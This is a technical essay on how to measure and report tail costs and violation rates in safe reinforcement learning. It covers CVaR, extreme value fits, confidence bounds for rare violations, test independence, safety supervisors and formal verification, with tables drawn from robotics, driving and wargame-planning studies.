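α means different things in different papers. Tetteh and Fleming use it for the fraction of worst episodes, so a smaller α means more caution. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) also measures its level from the worst outcomes. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count from the best outcomes, so a higher level means more caution. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give formulas of both kinds.

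In one of McCarthy and colleagues' tests, an agent must cross a maze within a cost budget of 5. The long path always costs 4. The short path usually costs 2, but costs 20 when a guard is present, which happens in 15% of episodes. Its average cost is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, so an agent that considers only the average may take it. CVaR instead averages the cost over only the worst episodes. If α = 0.05 is the fraction of episodes averaged, the short path's CVaR is 20 and the path fails. If the fraction is 1 − α, its CVaR is 4.84 and the path passes. McCarthy and colleagues clearly mean the worst 5%, and writing "worst 5%" avoids this ambiguity.

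### How the chosen fraction changes the impression

In the second warehouse test, from the previous section, T had 25 episodes with 2 violating steps each and N had 20 episodes with 20 violating steps each, out of 1,000. The next table counts each violating step as a cost of 1.

| Episode cost | T | N |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Worst 10% of episodes | 0.5 | 4 |
| Worst 1% of episodes | 2 | 20 |
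| Maximum | 2 | 20 |

N's developers could truthfully report a tail cost of 4, averaged over the worst 10% of episodes, or 20, averaged over the worst 1%. The worst 10% is 100 episodes, and 80 of those were clean, so most of the values in that average are zeros. The worst 1% contains only violating episodes, so its average reflects how long N's entries last.

When the chosen fraction includes every violating episode, CVaR equals the average cost divided by that fraction (0.4 / 0.1 = 4 for N), so it adds no information to the average. A tail measure is informative about the bad episodes only if the fraction is no larger than the share of episodes with a violation. When violations are rare, it may be simpler to report the number of violating episodes and their average cost.

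Since costs are never negative, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes (the CVaR) can't exceed ten times the overall average. A controller with an average cost of 2.5 or less therefore keeps its CVaR within a budget of 25.

### Five algorithms on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tails of five standard algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a simple robot drives to a goal or presses buttons among hazards. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, calculated its statistics, and averaged these over the available training runs. PointGoal1, the easiest task, is the only one on which they tested all five algorithms. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

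| Algorithm and task | Runs | Return | Average cost | Worst 10% | Share of all cost in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| FOCOPS, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
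| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| FOCOPS, PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

The tails are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25, so none of the nine rows is safe in the tail. Only CPO stays within the budget on average, so a reader of an ordinary results table would already have rejected the other eight. CPO's return was about a ninth of the best, so few people would have wanted to use it either.

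Tail figures are more useful for telling apart controllers with similar average costs. FOCOPS on PointGoal1 and SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2 have average costs of 52 and 51, but the averages over their worst tenth of episodes are 134 and 455. If each violating step adds 1 to the cost, the SAC-Lagrangian robot spends nearly half of its worst episodes in violation, on average.

Each run trained for a million steps, which is short for this field, so longer training might have reduced some of these tails.

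### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter methods in 38 training runs, each with a single seed.

| Family | How it works | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | pursues reward only in states where a network predicts that the controller can stay safe | 13 |
| Budget as state | shows the controller how much of its budget is left, and replaces the reward with a penalty once it has overspent | 4 |
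| Tail-driven Lagrangian | sets the weight on cost from the tail of the last ten training episodes | 12 |
| Tail critic | predicts a distribution of future cost for each action and penalises its worst part | 9 |

None of the 17 fully measured settings on PointGoal1, including one unconstrained reference, was tail-safe. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, while the figure for the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. For the two families also tested on PointButton1, that figure was between 200 and 420. The tail-driven method's signal was very noisy because the worst tenth of ten episodes is one episode.

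A controller can accomplish nothing and still have a terrible tail. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, which would explain the loss of return but not the rising tail. The tail plausibly rises because an overly cautious robot that ends up in a hazard stays there. In their recordings of other runs, the navigation episodes with the most violations accumulated them over much of the run.

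A further test, which varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, fits this explanation. It used one seed and the paper's own method, OQ-SAC, which combines a tail critic with exploration that favours uncertain but promising actions.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
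| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With two hazards, the robot made no progress and stayed within the budget in 94% of episodes, the highest share in the table. But the six episodes over budget must have averaged at least 177 to produce that tail value. The controllers for 8 and 16 hazards also rank differently on the two safety measures, so neither the share of safe episodes nor the tail measure can replace the other.

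### Safe tails in locomotion

The outcome was different on four tasks in which simulated bodies run under a speed limit. Bold figures below meet Tetteh and Fleming's requirement that every seed be tail-safe. Each cell gives the return, then the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868; **0** | 3,255; 597 | 3,146; 581 |
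| Hopper | 877; **1.0** | 1,164; 97 | 517; 18 |
| Ant | 2,656; **0.9** | 2,909; **6.1** | 171; 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617; 10.7 | 1,273; **6.8** | 551; 54 |

On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC eliminated violations in testing with a modest loss of return. On Walker2d it narrowly missed the standard because one of its five seeds had a tail of 28.3. PPO-Lagrangian's tails averaged a seemingly safe 18 on Hopper and 15 on Ant, but at least one seed exceeded the budget on each task. Averaging tails over seeds can therefore hide a bad controller, just as averaging costs over episodes can hide a bad episode.

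Some controllers were tail-safe without training on the tail, so OQ-SAC's success does not show that such training is necessary. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised only the average predicted cost was also tail-safe on every seed of HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. Some older methods were tail-safe too when they trained with a budget lower than the 25 used in testing. With a training budget of 10, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on HalfCheetah at a return of 1,693. On Hopper, a training budget of 5 gave tail-safe controllers with returns of 1,000 for SAC-Lagrangian and 1,319 for PPO-Lagrangian, both higher than OQ-SAC's average return. No budget they tried worked for PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah. The lower-budget tests used one seed each, but lowering the budget is so simple that any new tail method ought to be compared with it.

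Tetteh and Fleming think the tail is controllable when a controller can often complete an episode both safely and with a high return. That was common in the locomotion tasks. In navigation, the safe episodes either accomplished little or were rare, and on four navigation tasks no method was tail-safe. They call this an association. Some method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, but none did on any navigation task, so any other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. They also used a different fixed weight on cost for each task and mostly three seeds per method.

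### What tail-trained methods report after training

Several methods directly limit the tail of the cost distribution during training, but their papers don't always report it afterwards. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) give one of the fuller accounts in *WCSAC*. Their method replaces the predicted average cost in SAC-Lagrangian with a predicted CVaR. They tested it with three seeds, for 100 episodes each, on a small navigation task with a budget of 15.

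| Method | Return | Average cost | Worst 50% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained SAC | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, limiting the worst 50% | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, limiting the worst 10% | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian cut the average cost by 34% compared with unconstrained SAC, but the average cost of its worst 30 episodes, a tenth of the total, was 2.5 times that of SAC's worst tenth. Those 30 episodes accounted for almost all of SAC-Lagrangian's cost. Yang and colleagues pooled the episodes from all three seeds before sorting them by cost, so the 30 might all come from one bad controller.

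The fraction of worst episodes that a method is trained to limit also matters. WCSAC trained on the worst 50% kept that half as a whole far below the budget, but the worst 10% exceeded it. Reporting only the worst 50% would have made this controller look safe.

McCarthy and colleagues report results for the worst half and worst quarter of episodes for ORAC, the method on which OQ-SAC is based. They used shortened versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with a budget of 10, ten seeds and 100 episodes per seed. When trained to limit the worst half on PointGoal1, ORAC averaged 4.9 overall, 8.9 in the worst half and 12.4 in the worst quarter. On PointButton1, ORAC averaged 12.7 in the worst quarter and WCSAC averaged 11.4, both over budget even when trained to keep that quarter within it. McCarthy and colleagues call these failures marginal, which is fair for WCSAC's 14% excess but understates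 ORAC's 27%.

ORAC was designed mainly to stop cautious training from producing useless controllers. In the maze with the 15% guard, WCSAC learned the long path on only 60% of seeds and otherwise got stuck, while ORAC learned it on all ten. In another test, both methods controlled a building's heating and cooling through random power cuts. The costs of the worst 5% of simulated months were almost equal, at 703 for ORAC and 700 for WCSAC. But during the power cuts, ORAC broke the temperature limit less often, at a rate of 0.65 against 0.70. If developers know which rare event they fear, a separate figure for that event can be more informative than the worst 5% of total costs.

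*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of recent training episodes with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour, instead of estimating the tail. If the two differ too much, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost. Before the comparison, the method divides each cost by the budget and caps the result at 1, so it treats episodes with costs of 26 and 500 the same.

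Their main table reports "tail feasibility", the share of episodes within budget during the last fifth of training. On PointGoal1 this was 98.7% for SteinGate, 25.8% for CPO, and 98.8% for EVO, the method of Gao and colleagues. SteinGate's safe episodes earned an average return of 9.8, compared with only 3.7 for EVO's. This is a strong result on frequency, but tail feasibility does not measure how far the worst episodes exceed the budget, as its name might suggest. Suppose the robot spends all 1,000 steps in a hazard in 13 of 1,000 episodes, and exactly 25 steps, the full budget, in each of the 87 next-worst episodes. Feasibility is then 98.7%, but the worst 10% of episodes average about 152 steps in a hazard, six times the budget. The table neither indicates nor rules out that SteinGate behaves this badly.

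### Why a predicted tail can differ from the measured one

Training on the tail requires predicting it. A network called a critic estimates the distribution of future cost from each state and action, and the controller learns to avoid actions with a high predicted tail. Measuring the tail is much simpler and involves running the finished controller, adding up each episode's cost and averaging the highest totals. The predicted and measured tails can differ for several reasons.

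The original WCSAC assumes that future cost follows a normal distribution, so it calculates the CVaR of the worst 10% as the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. In the example at the start of this section, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The formula therefore gives 63 instead of the true value of 100, even when the critic estimates both the mean and the standard deviation exactly.

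The critic also discounts future costs. With the common factor of 0.99, a violation 100 steps ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) therefore converts a cost budget of 25 over 1,000 steps into a discounted budget of about 2.5. The conversion is accurate only if costs arrive evenly through the episode, and in bad episodes they may come in long bursts.

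That 2022 paper shows how large the disagreement can be. On PointGoal, the version of WCSAC that assumes a normal distribution was trained to keep the average cost of the worst half of episodes within a budget of 25, but the measured average was 38.3. The weight on cost had settled at a low value, apparently because the critic's estimate was within the budget. A version that learns the quantiles without assuming a distribution shape averaged 22.6 on the same measure, though its return was about half as high (9.2 against 19.5).

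Yang and colleagues attribute much of this to the assumption of a normal distribution, but the critic must have been wrong about more than the tail. They also trained the normal version to limit only the average, for which the shape of the tail is irrelevant, and its measured average was 40.4.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if the critic in WCSAC underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too weak to correct the behaviour. Training also favours actions that the critic rates as safe, and some get that rating only because of an error in the critic's estimate. Readers should therefore look for costs measured in fresh episodes after training rather than rely on the predicted tail.

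### Sampling error, single catastrophes and the growing maximum

Measured tails can also be unreliable when there are few episodes. As Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge, an estimate for the worst tenth of 100 episodes depends on only ten of them. If the warehouse developers tested N for only 100 episodes, they would expect two violating episodes, each adding 2 to the estimate. The true CVaR is 4, but the estimate would have a standard deviation of 2.8, and in about 13% of such tests it would be zero because no violation occurred.

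The estimate also tends to be too low. In the example at the start, each episode has a 10% chance of a cost of 100. A batch of 100 episodes with seven bad ones gives an estimate of 70, but a batch with 13 gives 100, not 130, because only the worst ten episodes count. Over many batches, the estimate averages about 88.

The best remedy is to run more episodes, which is easy in simulation. With a thousand episodes, the worst tenth contains 100 and the worst hundredth contains ten. On hardware this may be too expensive, so *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) derives bounds on CVaR from a limited number of runs and uses them to choose a robot controller by a lower bound on performance in the worst 10% of cases. Unlike a bare estimate, a bound accounts for the uncertainty from having few runs, but it still applies only to the conditions in which the robot ran.

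CVaR can also hide a single catastrophe. With 100 episodes and a budget of 25, a controller still counts as tail-safe if one episode costs 250 and the rest cost nothing. With 1,000 episodes, that one episode could cost 2,500, which is more than a 1,000-step episode can reach at a cost of 1 per step. The robot could therefore spend one entire episode among the workers and still pass with a CVaR of 10.

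The maximum would reveal that episode, but it tends to grow with the amount of testing. Suppose a failure with a cost of 500 happens once in 1,000 episodes on average. A test of 100 episodes has a 10% chance of including it, and a test of 1,000 has a 63% chance, so the developer who tests less will usually report the lower maximum. Maxima can be compared fairly only between controllers tested for the same number of episodes, and reports should give that number beside the maximum.

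These objections are good reasons not to rely on any one tail statistic, but they don't justify going back to the average. The average comes from the same 100 episodes, and a rare disaster makes it unreliable too. Developers already have every episode's cost when they calculate the average, so they could print the ten highest with almost no extra work. Ten costs of 30 have the same CVaR as one cost of 300 and nine of zero, but readers could see the difference in the printed list.

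### Extrapolating past the worst observed episode

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate costs higher than any seen in testing. Under broad conditions, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A negative ξ means the cost has a finite upper limit, while a positive one means very large costs are relatively likely.

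Gao and colleagues fit this distribution to the costs of a learned controller during training, and report that it matches the tail better than a normal distribution. Extreme episodes are scarce, which makes the fit unstable, so they add reweighted data from earlier policies. They set the threshold at the average cost, which seems low for a theory about extremes. Chemingui and colleagues doubt that such fits are reliable while the controller is still changing, and note that costs often pile up at zero or at a limit in ways the theory does not account for.

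Both objections are weaker for a finished controller. *Toward Scalable Risk Analysis for Stochastic Systems Using Extreme Value Theory* (Arsenault, Wang and Chapman, 2022) estimates risk in a chosen fraction of the worst cases from fewer than 50 independent runs. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (2022) fits a related extreme value distribution to the maxima of many batches to bound how far a robot can stray from its planned path. It accepts a bound only if the fitted shape parameter is negative, and it tests whether the distribution fits the data.

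The results depend heavily on the shape, which is hard to estimate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 episodes have a cost above 25, and that σ is 20. The next table gives the cost that one episode in 10,000 would exceed.

| Shape ξ | Estimated one-in-10,000 cost |
|---|---|
| 0 (the limiting case) | 149 |
| 0.2 | 272 |
| 0.4 | 576 |

With only 50 excesses, an error of 0.2 in the estimated shape is common, so a developer could not confidently tell these rows apart. Extrapolation also assumes that the worst episodes are more extreme versions of the bad ones observed. If N's sensor never dropped out during testing, a curve fitted to N's near misses with pedestrians would not predict what happens when the sensor does drop out.

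## How much a low or zero violation count proves

When a controller finishes its tests without a violation, the average cost, the CVaR and the maximum are all zero, but the true violation rate may not be. A controller that enters the keep-out zone in one episode in 500 has an 82% chance of completing 100 episodes without entering it. To judge a test with no violations, readers need to know how high the true rate could be.

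### The bound after a clean test

Suppose that each episode has the same probability p of containing a violation, independently of the others. The probability that all n episodes are clean is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true violation rate were above this bound, a test with no violations would have been less than 5% likely. The bound is close to 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Medical researchers call this the rule of three.

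| Clean episodes | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Twenty clean runs are compatible with a robot that breaks the limit in one run out of eight. A thousand clean warehouse episodes would take almost 28 hours, and a robot working round the clock could still have two or three violating episodes a day. Lowering the upper bound on the violation rate to one in 10,000 episodes would take about 30,000 clean episodes, or 35 days of driving. Some failure-rate targets in safety standards are far lower. For violations per hour, the bound after T clean hours is 3/T. The same reasoning gives the test distance needed for automated cars.

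Changing the confidence level changes only the 0.05, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out for small drug trials. The bound is about 2.3/n at 90% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the true rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want drug companies to use the rule of three when a side effect first appears after a drug goes on sale. If none of 300 trial participants had the side effect, its frequency would be listed as up to 1%, which may make it look more common than it is.

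When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Thoroughness matters for robots too. The collision detector that Pham and colleagues examined missed roughly four in five of the episodes with contact. If a detector misses 80% of violating episodes, 1,000 episodes with no detected violations give an upper bound on the violation rate of about 1.5%, instead of the 0.3% they would give if the detector missed none.

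A zero count also makes the relative reduction uninformative, because it is 100% whether the baseline had a violation in one episode of 20 or in 400 of 1,000. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* notes that the ratio of two risks becomes zero when one group has no events, and that researchers then can't easily give it a confidence interval.

### Bounds for a few violations

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends this reasoning to k violations in n episodes. It is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would have a probability of 5%:

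sum over i from 0 to k of [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

A lower bound is calculated from the probability of k or more violations. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end is slightly higher than the one-sided bound. After a test with no violations, that upper end is about 3.7/n.

Many papers instead use the normal approximation, with p̂ = k/n as the observed rate:

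p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The normal-approximation interval fails when the observed violation rate is near zero. With no violations, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% however few episodes there were. With one violation in 100 episodes, it runs from −1% to 3%, while the upper limit of the Clopper-Pearson interval is 5.4%. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of showing no violations, so this nominal 95% interval misses the true rate more than a third of the time.

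The Wilson interval is a common alternative. It asks which true rates p would make the observed rate unsurprising, and it calculates the spread from each candidate p instead of from p̂. With z = 1.96, its ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval is usually narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval and contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains it at least 95% of the time, whatever the sample size and true rate, which makes it the more cautious choice for a safety claim.

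Wilson intervals show that robot experiments with few trials establish little. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses ten trials per task and lists the interval for every possible result. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), a robot that assembled a gear in 25 of 30 trials has an interval from 66% to 93%. *VoLo* (2026), which uses 42 trials per system, gives a rule of thumb that the normal approximation needs n × p̂ × (1 − p̂) to be at least 5, where n is the number of trials and p̂ is the observed rate. A test with no violations always fails this rule because the product is zero.

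The warehouse developers ran many more episodes. Their Clopper-Pearson intervals are:

| Controller | Violating episodes of 1,000 | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 400 | 40% | 37% to 43% |
| T | 25 | 2.5% | 1.6% to 3.7% |
| N | 20 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% |

The data clearly separate N from U but not from T. Even if two controllers had the same true violation rate of 2.25%, their counts would differ by at least five violating episodes in about half of such tests. N's observed rate is 20% lower than T's, but the approximate 95% interval runs from a 55% reduction to a 43% increase. Against U, the interval runs from a 92% to a 97% reduction. The larger reduction, against the weak baseline U, is therefore also the more precise estimate, although N's own rate is equally uncertain in both comparisons.

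If the true rates are 2% and 2.5%, the developers would need nearly 14,000 episodes per controller, or about 16 days of driving each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### A pass mark for unseen controllers

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) bases an acceptance test on the Clopper-Pearson bound, for buyers who can run a controller but not look inside it. An episode fails if the controller misses its goal or exceeds the cost budget. A controller passes if the upper bound on its failure rate, at 90% confidence, is at most 5%.

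The study tested four algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with one trained controller for each combination of algorithm and task and 10,000 episodes per test. Two of the twelve controllers passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. The next table gives that algorithm's results.

| Task | Goal missed | Cost over budget | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot under a speed limit | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | pass |
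| Simple robot driving to a goal | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | pass |
| Car driving to a goal | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | fail |

The car controller would have passed if either kind of failure had been counted alone. It also failed because GS and colleagues tested each controller under nine levels of noise and wanted 90% confidence in all nine bounds together, which requires about 99% confidence in each. A single test at 90% confidence would have given a bound of about 4.9%, and the controller would have passed.

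The result depends even more on the cost budget. GS and colleagues trained the constrained controllers with a budget of 25 but tested them with a budget of 100. They also tried budgets from 25 to 1,500 under small disturbances. At a budget of 100, these disturbances barely changed the goal-driving robot's failure rate. The average upper bound for that robot was 3.3% at that budget but 47.5% at a budget of 25, so a pass means little unless the reader knows the budget.

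The number of episodes needed to pass rises quickly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%. These figures are for one test at 90% confidence:

| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

GS and colleagues suggest starting with few episodes and adding more only while a pass still looks possible. This saves time, but testers can't just apply the table's rows one after another, because each extra check gives the controller another chance to pass. A controller with a true failure rate of 5% has a 10% chance of passing after 45 episodes. If testers may continue to 77 episodes and accept one failure, its total chance of passing rises to about 14.5%. Testers should fix the number of episodes in advance or use a bound designed for repeated checks.

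### Why 12 violations in 200 missions are inconclusive

Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) report the bounds case by case in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*. They trained controllers to plan air strikes in a commercial wargame simulator, with one mission per episode. A mission counts as a violation if too few crewed aircraft survive (in practice, if any is lost), if one lands with less than 15% of its fuel, or if one enters closed airspace. They compared seven learning methods with three seeds each, and tested every controller on 200 new missions in each of five scenarios. The acceptable violation rate was 5% in every scenario.

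The next table covers an attack on an air base. HardNet-PPO, the paper's new method, chooses only from plans that a learned risk model accepts. The one-sided 95% confidence bounds are calculated from the counts.

| Planner | Violations in 200 | Observed rate | Upper bound | True rate against the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet-PPO, third seed | 1 | 0.5% | 2.3% | below |
| HardNet-PPO, second seed | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% | below |
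| HardNet-PPO, first seed | 5 | 2.5% | 5.2% | undecided |
| CPO, third seed | 12 | 6.0% | 9.5% | undecided |
| CPO, first seed | 34 | 17.0% | 22.0% | above |

A planner with a true violation rate of exactly 5% would average ten violations in 200 missions, but would have 12 or more about 30% of the time. Twelve violations are compatible with true rates from roughly 3.5% to 9.5%, so they don't show whether the planner met the limit. With 200 missions, the upper bound is at or below 5% for up to four violations and the lower bound is above 5% for 16 or more, while counts from 5 to 15 are inconclusive.

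A good planner can easily fail this test. One with a true violation rate of 3% would have four or fewer violations only about 28% of the time. When a planner fails, the remedy is to run more missions, because the result doesn't justify calling it either safe or unsafe.

Bagci and colleagues calculate the bounds separately for each scenario, and the first CPO planner's results show why. All 34 of its violations in 1,000 missions were in the air base scenario. The upper bound on the pooled rate is 4.5%, which would pass. That figure is correct for an equal mix of the five scenarios, but it would badly mislead a commander about to attack the air base.

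### What breaks the calculation

All these bounds assume that the tests are independent samples from the conditions of interest. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) formally assumes that the evaluators draw each test environment independently from the distribution of real environments in which the robot will work. Tests can violate this assumption in several ways.

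Episodes that share a scene or a seed are not independent. Suppose the warehouse developers run 1,000 clean episodes in 20 layouts of the hall, with 50 episodes in each. If the layout entirely determines whether N enters the zone, they have only 20 independent tests, and the bound is 13.9% instead of 0.3%. More often the layout matters only partly. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of samples as

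n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of episodes per layout and ρ is the correlation between episodes in the same layout. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces the 1,000 episodes to about 170 and raises the bound to 1.8%. Developers can't estimate ρ from a clean log, because it contains no violations that could cluster. It is simpler to use a new layout for every episode, much as GS and colleagues reset their simulator to a fresh random state each time.

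Choosing a controller by its results on the test episodes also invalidates the bound. Developers usually save many versions of a network, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose they test 20 checkpoints for 100 episodes each, and every checkpoint has a true violation rate of 3%. Each has about a 5% chance of showing no violations, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. The developers could pick that one and report a bound just under 3%, which would be false. To get a valid bound, they need to test the chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes.

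In HardNet-PPO, Bagci and colleagues set the final risk threshold so that missions from the end of training pass the 5% test, but they don't treat that pass as evidence about the finished planner. On new missions, the first seed's recommended plans for the air base had five violations in 200, one more than the test allows.

Ending episodes early reduces the driving time that a violation count covers. If a robot jams against a shelf after 10 seconds in half of its 1,000 episodes, it drives for about 15 hours instead of 28. With no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.2 per hour instead of 0.11, although the count per episode is zero in both cases. GS and colleagues count a missed goal as a failure partly so that a controller can't pass by ending its episodes early.

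Bagci and colleagues let their planners stand down, which removes the exposure and never causes a violation. In a scenario with an attack across open sea, HardNet-PPO had no violations in 600 test missions over three seeds. Two of the three planners had stood down, and the third flew every mission but destroyed nothing. One unconstrained PPO planner did find a safe and effective plan, which destroyed 87% of the target value with no violations in 200 missions.

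The training rules help explain why HardNet-PPO missed such plans. Showing that a plan's violation rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 trials without a violation, and a method that stops exploring after each violation may never complete that many. Bagci and colleagues therefore advise reporting a planner's violation rate together with how often it stands down and what its missions achieve.

Finally, a bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. The simple robot in the CORE-RL table failed in 2.9% of episodes with perfect sensors. When GS and colleagues added random noise scaled to 5% of each sensor reading's range, the robot failed in 38.9%. Both figures come from 10,000 episodes and have narrow intervals, so more episodes with perfect sensors would not have revealed the problem.

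A quiet test hall has the same effect. If a person crosses N's path in only one episode in ten, 1,000 clean episodes contain about 100 crossings, and N could still mishandle up to 3% of crossings. In a hall with two crossings per episode, N could then have a violation in nearly 6% of episodes, about 20 times the bound from the test.

### Zero collisions with a safety supervisor

When a machine runs with a safety filter, also called a supervisor, a count of zero describes the controller and supervisor together.

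*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car on a three-lane highway. The car's planner learns how much each passenger cares about speed, gentle acceleration and avoiding motion sickness. A supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds of the planned path four times a second and overrides the planner if it predicts the car could hit another vehicle or leave the road.

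The car had no collisions in 2,304 learning episodes or 1,188 evaluation episodes. With the final settings, the supervisor overrode between 0.625% and 4.271% of steps across nine combinations of passenger and sensitivity to motion sickness. Each rate comes from four one-minute episodes, so the supervisor overrode between 6 and 41 steps in four minutes. Some of those overrides may have prevented collisions, but the counts don't show how many, because the supervisor's check is deliberately cautious.

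Very different planners can have the same collision rate. Suppose a planner would crash in half of its episodes on its own, but a supervisor prevents 99.9% of those crashes. Its collision rate is then 0.05%, the same as that of an unsupervised planner that crashes in one episode in 2,000. But the supervised planner depends almost entirely on its supervisor to avoid collisions, and the supervisor's predictions about other drivers may be much worse on a real road. Running the planner in simulation without the supervisor would show how much it depends on the supervisor.

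Mo and colleagues report other problems that the zero violation count does not show. On 49 steps the supervisor found no acceptable command, so it chose the one that would delay the predicted violation longest. The car also exceeded its normal motion limits on 106 steps, 90 when the planner's optimisation failed and a simple fallback took over, and 16 during overrides. Its highest sideways acceleration, against a limit of 2.2 metres per second squared, was 11.7, which is more than the acceleration of gravity and would throw passengers hard against the side of the car.

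There were also fewer independent tests than episodes, because the evaluation reused the same four seeds per combination for 33 successive versions of the planner's settings. The upper bound on the collision rate is 0.25% if all 1,188 episodes are treated as independent, but 8% if only the 36 pairings of combination and seed are. The right figure is probably in between, since different settings make the car drive differently in the same traffic. Mo and colleagues rightly call the absence of collisions an empirical result, not a guarantee.

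### Sampling compared with formal verification

Formal verification replaces sampled episodes with a calculation that covers every starting state in a chosen region. One common method, reachability analysis, starts with a box that contains all the starting states. It then calculates boxes that contain every state the machine could reach before or at the controller's next decision, and repeats this for later decisions. If no box touches the unsafe region, the controller is safe over the decisions covered. If the next set of boxes also fits inside the current one, the controller is safe for all time.

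*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses this analysis to repair controllers that fail it. The controllers divide the possible states into small cells and take one fixed action in each. When a box touches the unsafe region, the method looks for a safer action, going back to earlier steps if it is too late to avoid the danger. It changes only the cells it needs to, then verifies the controller again.

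The next table compares sampling with verification. The rollouts are simulated runs from the region that the certificate covers.

| Task | Unsafe in 1,000 rollouts before repair | Cells changed to get a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Following another car, five controllers | 12.2% to 33.4% | 91 on average |
| Steering past two obstacles | 0% | 39 |
| Docking a spacecraft, first seed | 0% | 5 |
| Docking a spacecraft, second seed | 0% | none |
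| Docking a spacecraft, third seed | 24.1% | 3,309 |

After repair, none of the five car-following controllers had an unsafe run in 1,000 rollouts. On their own, those rollouts would show only that each controller's unsafe rate is probably below 0.3%. The certificate rules out a collision from any starting state in the region, for all time, within the model.

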